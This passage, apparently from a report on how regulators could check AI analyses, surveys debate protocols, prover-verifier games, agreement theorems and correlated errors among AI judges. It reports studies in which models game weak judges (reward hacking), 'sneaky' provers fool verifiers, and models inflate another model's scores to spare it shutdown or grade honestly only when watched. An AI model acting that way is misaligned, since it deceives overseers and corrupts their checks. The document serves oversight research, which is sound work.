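Typed claims require the sender's cooperation, but the method in *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) works on ordinary prose. One model extracts the claims in a document, and a second labels pairs of claims by whether one supports the other, attacks it or is unrelated to it. A solver then searches the resulting graph for large sets of claims that don't attack one another and can counter every attack from claims outside the set. The user can also add known facts and see which claims they contradict.

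The solver is exact, but it depends on two models that make mistakes. The first found the precise boundaries of claims in a standard set of student essays with an F1 score of 87%. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.) The second, the relation classifier the researchers deployed, scored about 79% on short argumentative texts. Of the attacks it reported, 89% were real, but it found only 70% of the real ones.

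A missed attack is the more serious kind of error for a relying party, because an objection that isn't in the graph can't count against the conclusion. When the researchers added facts that contradicted statements in an AI-written risk assessment, the system linked the facts to the statements. But they had picked both by hand, so the test didn't measure how often the system would catch a false claim. A graph can also be consistent and still wrong if nobody supplies the fact that would contradict it.

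Developer A could put much of its liver-safety analysis into a form that a machine can check. Besides recomputing the statistics, the regulator's assistant could then test a claim such as "no patient exceeded three times the normal limit" against the trial data, and confirm that the conclusion follows from the listed premises. A could also supply a proof that its statistical software calculates what it should. None of these checks would show that the premises are true. If A listed "twelve weeks is long enough for liver damage to appear" as a premise, Lean would accept whatever followed from it, and the regulator would still need a pharmacologist to judge whether twelve weeks is enough.

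## Debate, cross-examination and agreement between reasoners

A pharmacologist can judge whether a twelve-week trial is long enough, but a long analysis may rest on thousands of such judgements, and a regulator can't pay an expert to make them all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to settle a long argument by having someone check only a few well-chosen steps.

### Proof by questioning

Computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones.

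In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can be confident that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

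Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this kind of questioning can verify any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take exponentially long. But the theorem requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, which nobody can write for a question like whether a patient's drinking explains his enzyme levels.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. The paper cites a proof that no method with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

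### A debate about one patient

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover that gains by exposing flaws in the first prover's argument. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. They proposed debate mainly as a way to train models to give answers they could defend.

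Suppose A's model and B's assistant debate whether the drug injured one of the four patients, with a doctor on the regulator's staff as judge. B's assistant points out that the patient's liver enzymes rose fivefold after he started the drug. At this point the doctor might side with B. A's model replies that the patient was also taking an antibiotic known to raise them. B's assistant answers that he started the antibiotic nine days after the rise, and cites the pharmacy record. To verify this, the doctor only has to check two dates. A's model has no reply that would change the doctor's mind, so it concedes.

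The full case would be a tree with a branch for every possible reply, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both sides choose their best reply at every step. A debater that abandons its argument for a new one therefore loses.

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the primes in a huge range to show how few checks a debate can need. Their method would also work for counting patients. Suppose A's model reports that 12 of 1,024 patients had raised enzymes, when the true number is 13. It must then give a count for each half of the list. The two counts have to add up to 12, so at least one is wrong, and B's assistant identifies a wrong one. A's model then has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits only one patient is left, and the doctor reads one record instead of 1,024.

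Given enough rounds and debaters with unlimited computing power, debate can solve every problem that Shamir's theorem covers. Unlike that theorem, this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle. In practice, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they left as an open empirical question. In their only experiment, a toy one, competing agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

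### What an honest debater can afford

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater exponential computing time, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found protocols in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent without that limit. In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out its whole argument, the second points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest side does work proportional to about *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

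This protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge and debaters can question copies of either model that haven't seen the debate. If a model invents an answer to escape a difficulty, its copies don't have access to that answer, so theirs may contradict it.

The protocols also allow for people disagreeing with one another. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If its opponent objects, human raters look at it, and the model wins if roughly three-quarters of them see the flaw.

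The guarantee then depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to these judgements. Let *K* be the largest change in the conclusion's probability per unit change in the probabilities of the individual judgements. The number of human judgements the method needs grows with *K*², so for an argument of 10,000 steps, the method saves work only if *K* is far below 100. The constant factors are also so large that the published protocol requires millions of judgements on the disputed step even when *K* = 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how the number of judgements grows than as a procedure for a regulator.

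The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately and be able to write out an argument that a person with unlimited patience could check in full. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate transcript the judge must inspect, and finds that the number can be small even for complex tasks.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of work, so it would be better to split claims repeatedly, as in the patient count, where B's assistant could find the false half by counting. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument contains an error and can't find it, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

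A dishonest debater might claim that a number with several hundred digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but ordinary computers have no known fast way to find its factors, so it can't tell which range to challenge. It has to guess, and will probably lose.

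*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from Beth Barnes, who reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen on their own in debate experiments. A liver analysis could have the same problem if it combined hundreds of modelling choices that each looked reasonable but together hid a risk.

Their protocol no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right, and gains more the further off the estimate is. A human settles the final round.

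With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of containing no factor. A prover that can't locate the factor can't find a badly wrong estimate, so it gains little by hiding the flaw, and even less by doing so again in the next round.

The protocol has two guarantees. An honest prover can win if it can answer every part of its argument and the argument is stable. An estimator with computing effort comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The second guarantee is practical only if the prover splits each claim into only a few parts, because the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

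An argument is *ρ*-stable if

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance. A 100-step proof that fails if any step fails has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion worthless.

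The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

The protocol prevents dishonest debaters from benefiting from obfuscation, but it can't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are correct but unstable, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest. Their guarantee also concerns average rewards during training, so the regulator couldn't use it to determine who was right in a particular debate. Systematic errors in human judgement are another unsolved problem.

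### Checking a single prover

Debate assumes that the two models have similar ability and that at least one is truthful. If A's model is much better at pharmacology than B's assistant, it could win with a false argument. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong.

Suppose the liver conclusion would still hold if up to 5% of the judgements were wrong. The prover commits to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If more than 5% are wrong, 60 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time, whether the analysis contains a thousand judgements or a million. Separate proofs cover the computation that connects the judgements. The regulator would still need a reason to believe that the conclusion can withstand that many errors, because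 one overlooked patient can sometimes change a safety verdict.

A developer could also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They repeatedly trained small verifiers to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

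Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, but training it for checkability made it less accurate than it could have been. People working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. If the regulator doesn't know which kind of training A's model had, an easy-to-follow analysis could be either more trustworthy or more dangerous.

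### Debate with human and AI judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't help judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when human debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with AI debaters in the same situation. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer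 directly. These early results suggested that debate might help mainly by giving judges missing facts, though the models in the 2024 experiments are now out of date. In 2025 Rahman and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy on controversial claims.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings. It made no significant difference in the other two.

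Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the regulator could test in advance whether B's assistant is better than the regulator's staff at spotting unsound analyses, and whether the staff investigate the assistant's objections or simply repeat them. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange, so the regulator might not need A's model to reply.

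Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people, as well as AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
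| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people was statistically significant, but the group that saw debates had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of its improvement might therefore be a return towards chance, and 57.6% accuracy is still not very good. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The leading AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from debate and were more likely to be misled by it. Gemma's accuracy fell significantly after debate, while the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant.

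Debaters can also win votes with tactics unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or a strong early framing, though neither side could invent facts. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any one tactic.

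Of the manipulated debates, the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The rhetoric in an ordinary debate would probably be less effective. But training to win debates could have much the same effect as this selection, because it rewards whatever sways the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rewarded solutions it considered correct. The model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned more when the judge rejected a solution.

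With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the true answers, so debate achieved about 45% of the possible 4.7-point gain. The stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training.

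But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its criticisms. The researchers think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

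### Exchanging beliefs instead of arguments

Two reasoners can also exchange only their conclusions, as probabilities, and adjust them until they agree. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, update correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for a claim, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

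For example, suppose A's model and B's assistant both start at 50% that the drug is safe. A's model has trial results that are four times as likely if the drug is safe, which takes it to 80%. B's assistant has reports from another country that are twice as likely if the drug is harmful, which takes it to 33%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two sets of evidence are independent given the truth about the drug, the combined odds of safety are

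1 × 4 × ½ = 2 to 1

and both move to 67%.

A's model and B's assistant can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose all the liver injuries occurred in one of the trial's two groups. A's model knows only which group had the injuries, and B's assistant knows only which group took the drug. Each puts the chance that the injuries were in the drug group at 50%. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although their two facts together would settle the question. They would have discovered this by exchanging arguments.

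Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) addresses how long agreement takes, a question Aumann's theorem leaves open. It shows that two reasoners with the same prior can, with high probability, agree to within *ε* after exchanging on the order of 1/*ε*² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreement to within 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 bits, and agreement to within one point takes on the order of 10,000. Doing the calculations is much harder. Aaronson's procedure for reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/*ε*⁶, which is on the order of a million for agreement to within 10 percentage points.

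*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with calibration, meaning that events a reasoner calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Each party's forecasts must stay calibrated even among cases where the other party has just given a particular forecast. For instance, if B's assistant says 70% after A's model has said 90%, the event should happen in about 70% of such cases. The parties don't need a prior, let alone a common one, and they still agree about as quickly as in Aaronson's theorem. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than either could make alone. These guarantees apply across a long series of cases, so they would suit a regulator that handles hundreds of analyses better than one deciding on a single drug.

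More participants and more questions make agreement expensive. Aran Nayebi proved in 2025 that for *N* reasoners and *M* questions, there are cases in which any method must exchange at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

bits. Doubling the number of reasoners therefore quadruples this minimum, and no increase in their intelligence can remove it. Nayebi also allows them to start with different priors, but then they have to construct a common one, which gets harder as the number of possible situations grows.

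### When priors, concepts or incentives differ

A difference in priors can produce false agreement as well as disagreement. Suppose training has made A's model optimistic about new drugs, so it starts at 90% instead of 50%. The same trial results take it to about 97%. If B's assistant thinks that A's model started at 50%, it will infer that the evidence favours safety by 36 to 1. After allowing for its own reports, it ends at about 95%, and so does A's model. They agree only because B's assistant has counted the optimism of A's model as evidence. If it had known that model's prior, it would have stopped at 67%, and the two would still have visibly disagreed.

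The two systems may also define the same term differently. A's model might count any enzyme reading above three times the normal limit as liver injury, while B's assistant also requires a raised level of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears. Each could be perfectly calibrated by its own definition, but they would be exchanging probabilities of different events.

B's assistant could translate A's figures by working out how likely A's model would be to report them under each possible combination of patient characteristics, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations. It's usually easier to ask for the readings and apply B's definition. A shared data format would also help, because ten systems with different concepts need 45 translations to cover every pair, but only ten if each translates to and from a common format.

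Incentives are harder to deal with, because Aumann's theorem assumes that both parties report honestly and the company wants its drug approved. B's assistant can still learn from a biased report if the form of the bias is known. Suppose A's model calls every safe drug safe, but also calls half of all harmful drugs safe. A verdict of "safe" is twice as likely for a safe drug as for a harmful one, so it should raise B's assistant's estimate that the drug is safe from 50% to 67%. If A's model calls every drug safe, the estimate should stay at 50%, however confident the report sounds.

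In practice, B's assistant won't know exactly how A's model chooses what to report, but it can ask for the records behind randomly chosen claims. Like the Risk Manager's audits of the Trader, these checks should deter lying if the penalty is large enough. If the patient records are confidential, the regulator could have someone it trusts inspect them and report only whether they support the claim.

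## AI judges from different developers and the errors they share

Developers and researchers already use AI models to check other models on a large scale. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists the main uses of AI judges as grading benchmark answers, filtering training data, supplying rewards during training and monitoring deployed models. AI judges are far cheaper and faster than human reviewers.

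A judge from the same developer as the model it checks seems a poor choice, since both may miss the same errors. A rival's model seems more independent. In the drug case, the regulator could have B's assistant check A's analysis and then have a model from a third developer, C, check the analysis again. The extra check helps less the more often C's model misses the same errors as B's assistant.

### What a second pass adds

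In the earlier invented example, 76 sound and 4 unsound analyses passed the first check, which left the regulator 95% confident in each. Suppose C's model has the same error rates as B's assistant and its mistakes are unrelated. It then passes 95% of the 76 and 20% of the 4:

P(sound | two passes) = (76 × 0.95) / (76 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.20) = 72.2 / 73.0 = 98.9%

If an unsound analysis that passed B's assistant has a 60% chance of passing C's model too, the regulator's confidence rises to 72.2 / 74.6, or 96.8%. If C's model always repeats the first verdict, all 80 analyses pass again and confidence stays at 95%. The independent check removes nearly four-fifths of the regulator's remaining doubt, compared with about a third for the partly correlated one.

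Gorbett and colleagues give a general formula for what they call false agreement (FA), the share of false claims that both checkers accept. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, they will both accept a given false claim 4% of the time. If the second checker accepts 60% of the false claims that the first accepts, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they will both accept a given false claim 12% of the time. Whatever the correlation, the share of false claims that both accept can't exceed the share that the better checker accepts.

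In one study, 15 open-weight models from five families judged true and false claims. The researchers used probes to read some of the verdicts from the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the paired models came from the same family.

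In the regulator's example, two passes would leave it 97.4% confident if the correlation were 0.36. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 would raise that only to 97.8%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but the second checker passed 10% of unsound analyses instead of 20%, the regulator's confidence would reach 98.3%. So it should probably give accuracy priority over origin when choosing C's model.

### How often models make the same mistake

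*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers look plausible to almost everyone, but a checker that picks the same wrong answer can't help a regulator catch the error.

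Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, which makes it harder to find judges that are both accurate and independent. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

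Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as this pair would agree. If two models each give the right option 80% probability on average, and every question has four options, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent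 models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions, at 51% against 41%. Across the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

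Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes for *k* judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391)

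Nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (*n*), and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different understanding of words like "contradiction". Wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for about half of the errors on questions that all nine judges got wrong. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a separate test of which answer was better, so the choice of labels can't explain all of the shared errors.

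The best single judge matched or beat the panel in all of Kohli's tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions, with a majority vote of 15 models right 84.3% of the time and the best model right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one. Both comparisons slightly favour the best model, because the researchers identified it after seeing the correct answers. The regulator would need past cases with known outcomes to identify the best model this way.

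Correlations between pairs of judges also can't show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three checkers each pass half of all unsound analyses, and any two of them both pass a quarter, as independent checkers would. All three might pass the same quarter, or there might be no unsound analysis that all three pass. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring joint failures directly. On one mathematics test, all 17 models failed together on 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their correlations. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question. A panel that works well for one kind of analysis may therefore miss many errors in another.

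### Why rivals' models are alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same errors. If most online summaries of liver safety repeat an outdated threshold, models from A, B and C may all use it. Developers also use similar architectures and training methods, which can produce similar gaps. Some of the resemblance between models is harmless, because models that learn the truth should agree.

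Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct way for models to come to share errors. If C trained its model on answers from A's model, C's model may have learned that model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Its verdict on the liver analysis would then partly repeat the opinion of A's model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related problem called preference leakage, which arises when a model judges another model whose training data it helped produce. A regulator couldn't tell any of this from the developer's name and would have to ask C where its training data came from.

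It isn't clear how much each cause contributes. The characteristics that Kim and colleagues considered, including company and accuracy, explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement on errors. Shared text and undisclosed distillation could explain much of the rest, but these figures don't show that either does.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

A judge may also be biased towards its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it put it third, the bias is two places.

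All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by nearly three places and Qwen3.8 27B by about a third of a place. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows which judges were closest to the truth in each case. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because those ranks averaged about 3.4 and the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

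Hiding which model wrote each output doesn't seem to reduce a judge's bias toward its own work. When the researchers revealed the models' names, the bias fell by about 8%. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own, particularly on programming tasks. The outputs a judge recognises may be those most typical of its style, in which case the style could matter more than the recognition.

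Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour answers from models in their own family. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers that they had not written themselves. A family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This suggests that judges may be rewarding familiar wording, though the analysis can't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

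The order of the answers was a bigger source of error. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the two answers. These were older models, so the exact rate may not apply to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat.

Some apparent self-preference may just be ignorance. A model that has wrongly learned that twelve weeks is long enough for liver damage to appear will write that in its analysis, then approve the claim as a judge, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as a judge's extra tendency to favour its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. Switching to C's model as the judge should remove A's preference for its own work, but it won't help with the twelve-week claim if C's model has learned the same error.

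Context can also make a judge more lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated the same action as safer and more correct when the prompt presented it as their own. The effect was strongest when a model acted and rated the action in the same turn. A developer that tests a monitor on prepared transcripts could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own actions in deployment.

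Models may deliberately protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes simulations by researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which a model had to assess another model that would be shut down if it scored badly. All seven models tested showed some form of what the researchers call peer preservation. Some inflated the other model's scores, and in some cases they graded accurately only when they believed people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a shutdown.

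The researchers don't know why the models did this, and role-playing is one possibility. A routine check of a liver analysis also gives B's assistant much less reason to protect A's model. Still, the regulator would be wise not to tell the assistant that a bad verdict could lead A to withdraw its model.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers can also test each other's models instead of grading individual answers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

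OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than its own o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.

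In the other direction, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis. No model from either company appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, because they showed whether its models behaved well outside the areas it usually tested.

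OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping comparisons from the results. Each company knew its own models better than the other's. Some of OpenAI's test conversations also came from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular models, so replaying them with Claude could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. The AI judge that graded responses made enough mistakes to affect the result of one jailbreak test, in which the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the judge's errors.

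All the models involved are now out of date, but the design is still useful because a rival brings different tests and has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. However, the exercise studied how models tend to behave in artificial situations. It could have shown the regulator that A's model sometimes deceives people, but not whether the liver analysis was right.

The companies discussed a more formal version in 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report by the technology news site The Information, they and their lawyers considered a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, so the agreement would not have let either company catch a problem in the other's models before release. Each would also have promised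 not to keep the other's data.

The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that the talks nearly succeeded. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports second-hand that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some cooperation may continue.

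### Getting a more independent second opinion

A regulator that wants a panel should probably keep it small. In Kohli's study, five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did, and more sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. A different kind of checker may add more than another language model. For instance, a program can recompute the average enzyme levels without relying on any judgment about whether the drug is safe, and a pharmacologist may notice something that every model missed.

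The regulator can reduce some biases by checking each comparison in both orders and by never asking a model to grade its work in the conversation where it produced that work. It can also estimate the remaining bias and correct for it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with judges from three developers, does this with a statistical model that separates a judge's general strictness from its leniency towards its own family, and found that this leniency was modest. But this correction only addresses favouritism, so any error that all the judges share would remain.

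Human spot checks can find shared errors if people review some cases on which the judges agree. A pharmacologist who saw only the disagreements would miss the unsound analyses that both B's assistant and C's model passed. Random checks are slow, though. In the invented example, about 1.1% of analyses that pass both checks are unsound if the checkers' errors are independent, and 3.2% if unsound analyses that pass the first check pass the second 60% of the time. A pharmacologist who reviewed 100 analyses that passed both checks would expect to find one unsound analysis in the first case and three in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart.

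Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of known correct answers needed. If estimating A's error rate normally took 400 expert reviews, at least 200 would still be needed with the judge.

Planted errors give a faster estimate of how correlated two checkers' errors are. The regulator could take 200 sound analyses, have an expert put a serious mistake in each, and give them to both checkers. With the same error rates as before, about 8 would pass both checks if the errors were independent, compared with 24 in the correlated case. The estimate would apply only to mistakes like the planted ones, and an expert's deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than those a model makes naturally. Including real errors from past analyses, when the regulator has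 them, would be safer.

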